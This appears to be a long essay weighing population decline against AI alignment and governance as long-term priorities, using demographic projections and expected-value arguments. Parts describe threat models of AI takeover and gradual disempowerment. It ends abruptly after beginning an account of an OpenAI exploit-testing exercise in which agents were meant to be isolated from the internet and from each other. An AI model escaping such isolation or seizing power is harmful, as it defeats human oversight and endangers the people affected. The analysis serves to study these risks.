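# Population Size or AI Alignment and Governance: Which Should Lead Long-Term Priorities

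## What is being compared

Population size and the alignment and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) are two causes competing for the money and skilled people that foundations and governments can devote to the long-term future. Birth rates have fallen so far that the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the chance that the world's population will peak this century at 80 per cent. Some economists and philosophers see the decline that would follow as a threat to everything people might later achieve. Meanwhile, a handful of companies are building AI that may come to do most intellectual work better than people do. Other writers think that how this goes will affect the future far more than population size will.

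Money for raising birth rates might pay for grants to parents, cheaper childcare, or research into why people have so few children. Money for AI alignment and governance might pay for engineers who study how to keep AI systems under control, or for officials who write and enforce the rules. "Only two things are important right now in life: fertility and deep learning," said Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, in a lecture that the journalist Derek Thompson quotes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* (deep learning is the technique behind current AI). A funder who agrees would still have to decide which of the two should get the next billion.

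### The terms

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at the birth rates of a given year. Because it reflects a single year, it dips when women merely postpone having children. Demographers care more about completed fertility, the number of children women past childbearing age actually had, but they have to wait decades to count it. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, separates "period" from "cohort" birth rates for the same reason.

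The replacement rate is the fertility rate at which each generation is as large as the last. Fernández-Villaverde tells Thompson that the usual figure is 2.1 and not 2 because parents have about 105 boys for every 100 girls and some girls die before childbearing age. Mortality and sex ratios differ between countries. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports a new estimate, by Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, of about 2.20 for the world. They put actual world fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 and admit that the gap is within measurement error.

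Depopulation means a decline in the world population sustained over generations. It begins decades after fertility drops below replacement, because population size responds slowly to changes in birth rates, a delay known as population momentum. The large generations born in the 1980s and 1990s have been having children while their own parents are still alive, so the population keeps rising even though families are small. The campaign group Population Matters, in *Reproductive rights and the UN's 2024 population projections* (2024), cites the UN's estimate that momentum will account for 79 per cent of world population growth through 2054, or about 1.4 billion people. The delay also applies when births increase, so a policy that raised them tomorrow would add no adult workers for about twenty years.

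AI alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and society intend. AI governance means the laws, institutions and agreements that decide how AI is built, used and controlled. One can succeed while the other fails. For example, if a small clique controlled a perfectly obedient system, alignment would have succeeded but governance would have failed badly. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The AI transition is the period in which AI takes over most intellectual work and the resulting distribution of power is settled. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability.

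### A common scale

Births and AI safety look impossible to compare until one asks what each does to the value of the future as a whole. A short formula helps:

V = p × N × q

V is the expected value of the future, and p is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what the future could have held. N is the number of lives the future contains if it avoids one, and q is their average quality. The formula simplifies a model from Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018). For each future period, Sittler multiplies the probability of reaching it by the expected number of beings then alive and by the mean value of their lives, then adds up the products. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell use a related two-term formula, the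 chance of surviving this century times the expected value of the future given survival. Their second term combines N and q.

Suppose now that some programme changes all three terms slightly. Multiply out (p + Δp)(N + ΔN)(q + Δq), divide by V, and drop the products of two or more small changes, which are tiny. What remains is a sum:

ΔV/V ≈ Δp/p + ΔN/N + Δq/q

A lasting gain of 1% is therefore worth the same in any of the three. The size of V doesn't affect this comparison, because a vast future multiplies the value of a lasting gain in N or q as much as it multiplies the value of reducing extinction risk. Advocates of work on extinction often stress how vast the future could be, but that alone is not a reason to rank alignment above births. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) similarly argues that extinction risk mitigation is not uniquely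 cost-effective in standard population models.

People usually quote risk in percentage points, which differ from percentage changes in p. If the risk of existential catastrophe is 20%, cutting it to 19% raises p from 0.80 to 0.81, a gain of 1.25%. To match that, a birth-rate programme would have to raise N by 1.25%. On the UN's figure of 132.5 million births in 2026, that is about 1.7 million more births a year, with proportional gains in every later generation. If the risk starts at 50%, the same one-point cut raises p by 2%, and the programme would need about 2.7 million more births a year.

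The phrase "in every later generation" matters most. In a future of a thousand equally populous centuries, a policy that adds 1% to the population of one century and leaves the others unchanged raises N by only 0.001%. If instead the additional people and their descendants have children at the same rate as everyone else, the whole later population is 1% larger. Similarly, work on p achieves little if it averts a catastrophe this century but another is likely in the next.

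So priority depends on what a 1% gain costs and whether it lasts. Births affect N directly. Alignment mostly affects p, while governance affects both p and q, since a world that avoids ruin may still be run by a few people for their own benefit.

### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation assumes that the average future life is worth living. If q is negative, more lives and better odds of survival both make things worse. Sittler takes this possibility seriously because N, in his model, counts every being that matters morally, including those with no power over their own lives. He gives the example of factory farming. People killed 65 billion chickens for meat in 2016, and a reader who gives much weight to such lives may doubt that the total value of present lives is positive, let alone that of future ones. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, points out that giving priority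 to extinction risk assumes that human survival and expansion into space would be highly valuable. MacAskill and Trammell assume that q is positive. Even a q slightly above zero makes the comparison difficult, because a modest absolute improvement is then an enormous proportional one.

The three terms also affect one another. *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) warns that the population could become so small that a threat a larger one would survive could wipe it out, in which case N would affect p. More people may also make more discoveries, which would raise q. AI might change N far more than any family policy could, especially if digital minds (AI systems or emulated brains that may have experiences of their own) count as lives. The formula is still useful for accounting, provided that one traces a programme's effects through all three terms and doesn't count births only under N.

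Preventing a catastrophe is worth less if catastrophes are more likely in worlds whose futures would be worse anyway. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the best feasible value if it survived; a badly run one has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. Averaged over both, a surviving future is worth 10%. But someone who prevents a catastrophe has a 95% chance of having done so in the badly run world, so the future they saved is worth only 1.9% on average. The numbers are invented, and MacAskill and Trammell allow that other correlations could have the opposite effect, but a fivefold discount is large enough to change a ranking of priorities.

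The comparison could also count one loss twice. A population that dwindles for centuries and never recovers could count as a small N or as a failure of p. Either is fine as long as the loss is counted only once. Sittler complains that the term "existential risk" covers extinction, a permanently bad future and a permanently small one without distinguishing them. MacAskill and Trammell set a much lower threshold than most definitions do. They define a catastrophe as leaving the future within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where 100% is the 99.99th percentile of the outcomes one thinks possible.

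The most disputed assumption is the multiplication by N. It treats a future with twice as many equally good lives as twice as good, in line with the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson derives the importance of large numbers from Impartiality, Additivity and expected value theory. Additivity is slightly looser than the total view because it also allows critical-level views, on which a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold c. The formula then becomes p × N × (q − c), and lives that are only barely good count against the total. On views that give no weight to creating people, N has no value in its own right, and births matter only for what the additional people do for others. But these views also remove much of the value of preventing extinction, since most of what extinction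 would destroy is lives that have not begun.

### What it means for one cause to dominate

People who say that AI dominates population, or the reverse, may mean that more total value depends on the dominant cause, that the next unit of effort does more good there, or that it deserves all the effort. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The total value at stake is a bad guide to where to spend the next dollar. Sittler, borrowing a model from the philosopher Toby Ord, supposes that humanity faces the same risk of extinction in every century. The expected future lasts 99 centuries if that risk is 1% and one century if it is 50%, so 99 times as much is at stake at the lower risk. Yet removing this century's risk entirely adds one century in both cases, because when the risk is small, the future is longer but there is less risk to remove.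 This result depends on the risk staying constant. If the risk is 10% for ten centuries and 0.1% ever after, halving this century's risk adds about 19.5 centuries. Anyone who expects the AI transition to end the dangerous period of history is in effect assuming that risk will fall in a similar way.

An example by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, which Masrani quotes in his critical blog post *Against Longtermism*, illustrates a marginal calculation. A donor called Shivani considers a billion dollars of grants aimed at preventing great wars and improving knowledge of how to design institutions. She thinks there is a 1% chance of a world government in the next century, that the grants would raise average wellbeing under it by 0.1%, and that this effect has a 0.1% chance of lasting until civilisation ends. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of one part in 100 million. If there are a quadrillion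 future lives, that is equivalent to ten million lives, or 100 for each $10,000. A birth-rate programme would match this if the same billion dollars added ten million good lives over the whole of the future. But nobody has measured the 0.1% chance of lasting, and if the true figure is a hundredth of that, the gain is also a hundredth as large, so the calculation is useful mainly for identifying which guess to debate.

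Nor does being the better use of the next billion entitle a cause to every billion after it. Funders take the best opportunities first, so returns fall as spending rises. Take the simple case in which AI work affects only p and family policy affects only N, and divide a budget B between them, with x going to AI. If both fields have falling returns, V is greatest where

p′(x)/p(x) = N′(B − x)/N(B − x)

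that is, where the last dollar in each field produces the same proportional gain. Putting everything into one field is right only if its last dollar still beats the first dollar in the other. That can happen, particularly when nobody knows how to spend the first dollar well.

### Where the positions part

Those who put population first hold that people both benefit from progress and produce it, so a shrinking humanity endangers everything else. Those who put alignment and governance first hold that the AI transition may permanently settle the future before any change in birth rates has time to matter. A third group would divide the effort, because forecasts are uncertain and returns diminish in both fields. Some of the best-known sources for the first position don't go as far as putting population first. In *Depopulation and Longtermism*, Geruso (2025) asks people concerned with the far future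 to include depopulation on their agenda, but doesn't ask them to make it their top priority.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an additional good life makes the world better in itself, and whether a larger population still speeds up progress once machines can also generate ideas. People also disagree about governing capacity, a society's ability to make sound collective decisions, fund them and carry them out. A large, young population might govern AI better than a small, old one, or governing AI might depend on a few thousand specialists whom any big country could supply. They disagree more sharply about timing. A child born next year will start work in the late 2040s, after the AI transition if timelines are short and in the middle of it if they are long. Gains of either kind may not persist, since later generations may undo a rise in fertility and new technology may undo a gain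 in safety. Tractability is a problem for both camps. Geruso concedes that governments have not been effective at making large, sustained changes to fertility, and alignment researchers have to prepare for superintelligent systems that do not yet exist.

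## The case for putting population first

Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, have written the most developed case for treating depopulation as a threat to the long-term future. It appears in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), circulated as a working paper in 2023, and in their popular book *After the Spike*, excerpted in Literary Hub. They point out that two-thirds of people already live in countries where birth rates are too low to sustain the population. If the whole world settles at such rates, humanity could shrink within a few centuries to a small fraction of its present size, and they find no sign that birth rates recover by themselves. A much smaller humanity might discover less, struggle to keep a complex economy going and lack the means to deflect an asteroid. Anyone who hopes for a long and good future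 therefore has a reason to care how many people live in the next few hundred years.

The chapter's argument rests on what people contribute to progress and survival. Geruso and Spears also think that additional good lives are valuable in themselves, which they argue in the book but set aside in the chapter. In both, they argue against the old worry about overpopulation. Oppenheimer (2025) introduces a public conversation with them in *Making the Case for People* and summarizes their view as the claim that humanity's problem will be too few people.

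### From birth rates to future lives

Spears and Geruso use a cohort-component model, a standard demographic tool that follows the people born in each year as they age, have children and die. Every country follows the UN's medium projection until 2100. Over the following few decades, each country's total fertility rate moves to a common level and then stays there. In the main example, that level is 1.66, the US rate in 2020.

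From that point the arithmetic is simple. If F is the fertility rate and R the replacement rate, each generation is F/R times as large as the one before. With R at about 2.07, a rate of 1.66 makes every generation a fifth smaller than its parents' generation. The number of births halves every

T × ln 2 / ln(R/F)

years, where T is the length of a generation. If T is 30 years, the answer for 1.66 is 94 years, close to the century that births take in the full model to fall from 20 million a year to 10 million. The total number of future births is also finite, because a series in which each term is 0.8 times the last adds up to only five times its first term.

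In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill imagines ten billion people living on Earth at a time for 500 million years. Drawn with one stick figure for every ten billion lives, that future would need five million figures, while a future with a fertility rate of 1.66 would need three. About 120 billion births have taken place so far, and at that rate fewer than 30 billion would follow, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to about 20 million by 2350, a level last seen in the ninth century.

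Spears and Geruso repeat the exercise for other long-run rates:

| Long-run fertility rate | Place with a similar rate in 2023 | Share of world population in countries at or below it | Share of all human births still to come | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 43% | 23% | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 38% | 18% | 2345 | 2445 |
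| 1.5 | Europe | 25% | 15% | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 19% | 14% | 2240 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 1% | 14% | 2235 | 2270 |

They conclude that the exact fertility rate hardly matters as long as it is well below two. That is about right for the total number of births, but not for the dates. Their (admittedly arbitrary) marker for when a complex economy might be in trouble is ten million births a year. Births fall to that level in 2270 at a rate of 1.0, but not until 2660 at 1.8. In those extra 390 years, governments could find a response or technology could make one unnecessary.

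At a fertility rate of 1.66, only about 3 billion of the remaining births come after 2345, so nearly all the lives that MacAskill counted but the projection leaves out would come much later. Those lives depend on the decline stopping. If it stopped at 20 million births a year and humanity then lasted a million years, there would be 20 trillion more lives, several hundred times the projected remainder. A few centuries of low fertility would therefore prevent most future lives only if the decline never ended or a disaster killed the small population that was left. Spears and Geruso would probably not object, since they doubt that the decline would continue until the last couple had one child. They use the projection to show how soon the population could become small enough to be vulnerable.

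Even a population decline that ends could do great harm. According to the Literary Hub extract, each decade of delay in starting a recovery makes the eventual stable population 8% smaller. This matches the book's fertility rate of 1.6, at which each generation is about 23% smaller than the last, or 8% a decade over 30 years. In the formula V = p × N × q, a permanent 8% loss of N is as bad as a fall in the probability of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to under 74%. The 8% figure is probably the strongest single number in favour of putting population first, but it assumes that once fertility returns to replacement, the population stays forever at whatever size it has reached. If the population later grew again to some limit set by land or technology, the only loss from the delay would be the smaller generations in between.

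### How the projection compares with newer figures

The US rate used as the main example has since fallen. In *Demographic and Contraceptive Research, Technology, and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*, Engelman (2026) puts it at 1.57 for 2025. He is not an alarmist, and told a UN commission in the same talk that the world population is unlikely to decline any time soon.

The United Nations' central projection still has the world population growing for about sixty years. *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024) puts the peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a decline to about 10.2 billion in 2100. The UN put the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. A new edition of the projections was due in July 2026. *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), from the Overpopulation Project,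 a group that campaigns for smaller populations, reports that the UN has postponed it to 2027, partly because of aid cuts. The UN Population Division still presents the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

Other forecasters expect the peak sooner. When Spears and Geruso compared forecasts in 2023, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria expected it in the 2070s, though by the time of the book that had moved to the 2080s. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington expected it in the 2060s. Both institutes projected a world fertility rate in 2100 almost identical to the main example's 1.66, while the UN projected 1.86. The disagreement is partly about method. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Emptying Planet*, a speaker from IHME objected that the UN's fertility projections in effect use time as a proxy for whatever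 changes people's choices.

Fernández-Villaverde is more pessimistic than either institute. He told Thompson that the world population will start to fall in 2055. His paper with Norrick puts the peak at about nine billion in 2056. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that they prepared the paper for the *Annual Review of Economics*. Qazinform notes that their forecast is close to the UN's low-fertility scenario, in which the population peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, follows that scenario to the end of the century, when the population is down to 7.0 billion.

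Recent UN projections have mostly been too high, as Fernández-Villaverde would predict. Qazinform reports that the UN's projection of world population in 2100 dropped from 11.21 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in 2024. Thompson cites an especially large error in South Korea, where UN demographers expected 350,000 births in 2023 and there were 230,000. But births haven't yet fallen to the UN's low scenario everywhere. China had 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie, somewhat closer to the 6.2 the UN expected than to the 4.7 in its low scenario. Wood Mackenzie's analysts expect the next UN revision to be less extreme than the low scenario. A fair guess is that world population will peak in the 2060s or 2070s, between the dates in the UN's main and low scenarios.

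This changes the dates in the longer projection more than its shape. If 7.0 billion people are alive in 2100 instead of 10.2 billion, and fertility then settles at 1.66, every later milestone comes about half a century earlier, or more if the smaller population is also older.

### Whether fertility recovers by itself

The case depends on low fertility lasting. The main evidence is Spears and Geruso's count of 27 countries with trustworthy records where completed fertility among women born since 1950 has fallen below 1.9 children per woman. It has not since risen above two in any of them. Their latest figures are 1.8 for Canada, 1.7 for Scotland, 1.5 for Taiwan and 1.4 for Japan. The book counts 26 countries, also with no recoveries. Their later article, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, traces the decline both to more women having no children and to parents having fewer.

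The record of zero recoveries in 27 countries is impressive but short. Only women born before about 1980 have finished having children, so it spans roughly one generation. If each country independently had a 10% chance per generation of climbing back above two, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the 27 did. The record is therefore some evidence that the true chance is lower. Yet even a 10% chance per generation would give a country a better than even chance of at least one recovery in 240 years. The evidence is also weaker than 27 independent trials would provide, because many of the countries have similar economies and cultures. The count starts too late to include the mothers of the baby boom after the Second World War, which Geruso and Spears call a temporary blip. Sweden's history supports that view, since fertility there rose to local peaks in 1901, 1946 and 1991 and never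 returned to any of them.

For longer horizons, Spears and Geruso cite Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, statisticians at the University of Washington, who put the chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300 at about 90%. Their median forecast for that year is 1.72 children per woman. Population scientists surveyed in 2011 had guessed a similar long-run figure, 1.75. It is hard to know how much to trust these forecasts, because no modern society has had low fertility for anything close to three centuries. Still, the 90% is an explicit estimate, and Spears and Geruso acknowledge the remaining 10% chance of a reversal.

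Spears and Geruso argue that fertility will not necessarily fall to about two and stay there, because couples control only the size of their own families. Many people expect it to settle at two because families often want two children. Spears and Geruso give the example of nine women, of whom one has no children, two have one, five have two and one has three. They look like an ordinary group of friends, but they average 1.67 children each and would need between three and four more in total to replace themselves.

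Countries' fertility rates have kept falling past two children per woman. A woman in Mexico could expect to have seven children in 1970, about two in 2014 and 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. Fernández-Villaverde, who wrote his doctoral thesis on why fertility falls, told Thompson that in 2001 he would have expected Colombia's rate to reach 1.7 or 1.8 by now, but it is about 1.1. His paper with Norrick covers 236 countries and territories. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the country-specific trend is downward in 219 of them and levelling off in none.

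Geruso and Spears have the stronger argument on this objection, with one qualification. They say that no known force would push fertility back up, but they describe one in the Literary Hub extract. If a shrinking population led to a disaster that made the world poorer, people might have more children again, as people in poor societies tend to do. Geruso and Spears have shown only that no *welcome* automatic correction is in sight. They also argue that to stabilise at any size, even 500 million, the world would have to bring fertility back up to two and keep it there, which should trouble people who would like a smaller population.

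A different hope is that the Amish, or some other group with large families, will grow until it makes up most of humanity. For this to work, the number of children per woman, multiplied by the share who stay in the group and keep its habits, has to exceed replacement. A group averaging six children per woman grows if just over a third of them stay, but a group averaging 2.5 needs more than four-fifths to stay. Spears and Geruso think both factors make this unlikely. "High fertility" once meant six children and now often means 2.5. In India, fertility is falling in all sixteen groups they distinguish by religion, region and education. Many children also leave. They cite the economist Tom Vogl's estimate that, in populations with fertility below three, differences between families with many and few children raise the overall rate by only 4% on average, which would turn a rate of 1.66 into 1.73.

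Geruso and Spears also cite simulations by Warren, in which a group with very high fertility needs around seven centuries to have a major effect on the world population. That delay is a good reason to discount such groups when considering the year 2300, but a poor one when considering the year 3000. If a community of a million people grew by half every generation, it would reach a billion in about 500 years, however small the rest of humanity had become. Geruso and Spears doubt that a group could keep its discipline as it grew to hundreds of millions, and they may be right, but there are many such groups and only one needs to succeed. High-fertility groups would therefore do little to prevent a deep fall in population over the next few centuries, but they make it less likely that the fall continues to extinction.

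Some critics think the whole exercise proves very little. The media scholar Dave Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, compares it to the way influencers on LinkedIn talk about compound interest, only in reverse. Almost any rate will produce an alarming number if one compounds it for long enough, and people who are not yet born may want different families from ours. (Nater (2025), in *Population collapse*, also disputes that more people would live better, which is a separate question.)

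Geruso and Spears answer that their projection depends on families staying as small as they already are in much of the world, not on family size continuing to fall. They state it as a conditional: if the average falls below two children and stays there, the population shrinks exponentially. They also say that longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, take asteroids and destructive AI seriously without being sure of either.

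These points are fair, but holding a birth rate constant for 300 years assumes what ten generations will want. A forecaster who had done the same in 1726 would have missed both the collapse of child mortality and the fall in family size. Spears and Geruso note that the UN's 1990 projection for 2025 was only 3.6% off, and its 1968 projection for 2000 only 4.6% off. But they attribute this accuracy to population momentum, since most of the people being counted were already alive when the forecasts were made. Momentum doesn't help predict how many children people will want in 2300, and even over short periods the UN can badly misjudge births, as it did in South Korea. The projection is best read as a scenario with a substantial probability, perhaps a high one for the next century or two. Ranking it against AI would still require estimating how likely it is and how much a given amount of money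 would change it.

### The race against AI

Spears and Geruso respond briefly to the objection that human numbers will matter less if machines do most research within decades. Humanity may be racing towards technological abundance, they write, but "depopulation could win the race". They allow that artificial wombs and robot nannies might one day replace the work of having and raising children, or that the minds that matter in the distant future might not be human. But they ask whether anyone should be confident that this will happen in the next 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers has fallen too far.

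This argument treats a larger population as insurance. If abundance comes first, the additional people will not have been needed to produce it, but if technology stalls, they could get it moving again. The insurance is worth less to people who think a stall is unlikely. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that machines will take over research before human numbers matter should count only a tenth of what additional people would contribute to progress. The additional lives may also be good in themselves, but the chapter leaves that out, so the discount applies to its whole case.

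Geruso and Spears set a high standard by asking for confidence, when a funder choosing between the two causes needs only probabilities. Depopulation is also slow. Even in the UN's low scenario, the world would have seven billion people in 2100, about as many as in 2011, though far more of them would be old. AI progress would probably have to stall for a century or more before a shortage of people could prevent abundance. A shrinking workforce could even speed AI up because, as Wood Mackenzie points out, it gives firms more reason to invest in automation. The race passage is a good reply to someone who is certain that technology will make population irrelevant, but a much weaker reason to put population ahead of AI safety.

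### Why start now, and with what

Spears and Geruso argue against waiting to act, even if shrinkage is decades away, partly because they think nobody has an incentive to prevent it. Parents bear most of the burden of raising a child, while the benefits of a larger population go to everyone, including people in other countries and later generations. Economists call this an externality, and markets left alone handle externalities badly. Spears and Geruso also cite the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues, who warn of a "low fertility trap", in which larger families become harder to choose once jobs, housing and expectations are built around small ones. And if humanity can only ever stop the decline, not reverse it, stopping it sooner would leave a larger population from then on.

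Geruso and Spears propose no policy. They ask only for basic research into the causes and consequences of falling fertility and the possible responses, because they say nobody really knows why it is falling. One economic theory is that parents have fewer children to spend more on each, but that doesn't explain why so many people have none. Paid work for women can't be the whole reason either, because fertility is below replacement in south India, where only a minority of women have paid jobs. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick offer only a conjecture, that modern life makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none.

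They compare the state of knowledge with climate science in the 1960s, when a White House report called carbon dioxide a pollutant decades before anyone could have designed today's energy policy. The comparison is a good reason to start early, but it is less encouraging about results. Climate scientists in 1965 knew that burning fossil fuels was the cause, so they knew roughly what would have to change. Nobody can yet say the same about birth rates. A research programme would cost little compared with grants for parents, so spending the first few million dollars is much easier to justify than spending the next billion.

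When Spears and Geruso described their ideas to a colleague in public health, she warned that politicians who favour coercion and inequality would use the threat of depopulation as cover. They accept the warning and oppose forcing anyone to have children, but research would still carry this risk because neither they nor a funder could control what governments did with the findings.

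## The case for putting alignment and governance first

In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger says people already leave decisions to AI, "including life-or-death decisions like who to kill in a war". Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, adds that people hand over more power as AI automates more of the economy. Those who put alignment and governance first think this could continue until AI systems, or whoever controls them, can determine how the future goes.

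An AI system might wipe people out while pursuing a goal that requires resources they depend on. A company or government might use obedient systems to overpower everyone else. People might also lose influence without any attack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, to describe this last possibility, in which many parts of society each drift away from human control and together produce a loss that nobody chose.

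If AI does gain that much influence, what it pursues and whom it obeys will matter more than almost anything else people can change now. Misaligned systems could kill or sideline everyone, and obedient ones controlled by the wrong people could leave humanity badly governed for a very long time. A change in birth rates would do little to prevent either outcome. Children born in the 2030s because of a family policy would share everyone else's fate if the AI transition went badly. If it went well, a society whose machines did most of the work would be better able to reverse population decline than any government is today. That last claim is the least certain, because people able to raise more children may still not want them.

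### Why a small cut in risk outweighs a long delay

This way of setting priorities is older than the current worry about AI. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked what it costs to delay the settlement of space. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and estimated how many human minds its stars could power if people turned the energy into computation:

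10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain = 10³⁸ minds at once

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means losing 10³⁸ potential lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. He also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that simulated minds count, assuming ten billion biological humans around each star. That gives 10²³ people at a time and a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

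The arithmetic is right, and although the inputs are very speculative, Bostrom's conclusion hardly depends on them. He argues that the numbers favour safety over developing technology as fast as possible, because galaxies last for billions of years and nobody can change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. If the usable period is a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the whole. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point gains at least that much, so it is worth a delay of ten million years, which is Bostrom's figure. He concludes that a total utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk. Even if people never settled space but could live on Earth for another 500 million years, a percentage point would be worth a delay of five million years.

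The strongest number in the case for population is Geruso and Spears's estimate that each decade of delay reduces the eventual population by 8%. Bostrom doesn't discuss birth rates, but his argument implies a far smaller loss. In his view, stars and energy determine the eventual population, so a decade's delay loses ten years out of a billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of eight million, and nearly all of that difference depends on whether a shrunken humanity could later expand. If it could, even a thousand-year setback would lose only a millionth of the total, the same expected loss as a 0.0001 percentage point increase in existential risk.

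However, Bostrom's argument doesn't show that AI is the right place to spend money. It covers existential risk of every kind, and it implies that anything that changes the probability of survival, however slightly, outweighs everything that doesn't. Population size would therefore matter too if a smaller humanity were more likely to die out or never leave Earth. Someone who accepts the argument should compare how much each programme changes the odds of survival. The case for AI then depends on evidence that AI is a large part of the risk and that people can reduce that risk.

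Bostrom reaches a weaker conclusion for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On that view, if nobody alive today will benefit from settling space, sudden extinction is bad mainly because it cuts about 40 years from each living person's life. Writing when there were six billion people, he considers this loss similar in scale to world poverty and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be very important but would not outweigh everything else. If people alive today might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, they would also have a reason to want it soon, and would have to weigh speed against safety.

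### From survival to quality

William MacAskill thinks longtermists have concentrated too much on survival. In the Forethought essay *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding near-term catastrophe, but that a surviving future would achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible one. He says these numbers are close to his own views. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would then add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

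In general, if S is the chance of survival and F is the share of achievable value given survival, the ratio is

S(1 − F) ÷ [(1 − S)F]

If the chance of survival (S) is 95% and a surviving future would achieve 5% of what is possible (F), the ratio is 361. It rises to 9,801 with S at 99% and F at 1%. But with S at 80%, the ratio is 4 if F is 50%, and the two gaps are equal if F is 80%. The huge ratios therefore depend on expecting survivors to achieve little of what is possible. MacAskill defends that expectation later in the series, arguing that a flourishing future is a narrow target and that people are unlikely to reach it.

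F can include the number of lives as well as their quality, so the essay doesn't automatically favour AI work over births. On MacAskill's figures, a permanent 1% rise in F is worth as much as cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.2%, whether the rise comes from more people or from better lives. His argument bears on AI through the work he considers promising: preventing a few people from concentrating power, giving advanced AI good values as well as making it correctable, and improving early decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. Governance can affect all of these, but a birth rate of 2.1 wouldn't settle any of them. People who accept his argument should probably move some effort from preventing an AI takeover to deciding who holds power afterwards.

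MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are in the same range of priority. He calls doubtful tractability the strongest argument against his position, and the factor of 36 compares complete solutions to both problems, which nobody can achieve. On the same figures, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole risk of catastrophe, but it is hard to identify a law or institution that would produce even this modest-looking increase.

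### "2100 is not a real year"

The blogger Scott Alexander made a more direct case against worrying about population in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (2022). He wrote that the world population would keep rising for about 80 years and would not fall below its 2022 level for centuries, if ever. But he said his real argument was that "2100 is not a real year", and that it was a mistake to think about it at all. He expected a technological singularity before then, a change so profound that speculating about what comes after is pointless. He thought it would probably involve AI or, failing that, genetic engineering for intelligence, and he gave a 5–10% chance that neither kind would happen by 2100.

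The demographic half of Alexander's argument has held up poorly, since newer projections put the population peak sooner and the lowest of them show fewer people in 2100 than today. The half about AI has held up much better. No singularity has happened, but Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports a September 2026 essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he was increasingly confident the present pace could extend into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. He works for a company that sells AI, so his confidence is weak evidence by itself. But someone in his position would have been unlikely to write this if Alexander had been badly wrong about the direction of AI.

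Four years can't confirm a 90–95% forecast for the rest of the century, though, and Alexander never derived his figure. Even if the figure is right, it makes preparing for a populous or empty 2100 ten to twenty times less valuable, and a sufficiently cheap and effective birth policy could make up for that reduction.

If nobody can say anything useful about life after a singularity, it is hard to see how anyone could know that work on AI will improve it. Supporters can reasonably reply that alignment and governance work is aimed at the transition itself, while there are still companies to regulate and systems to correct. But they must then believe that systems which behave well at the start make a good outcome more likely, and so give up the claim that the future beyond the singularity is wholly unpredictable.

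### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, and meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the others. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent had to use a given weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof of success. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

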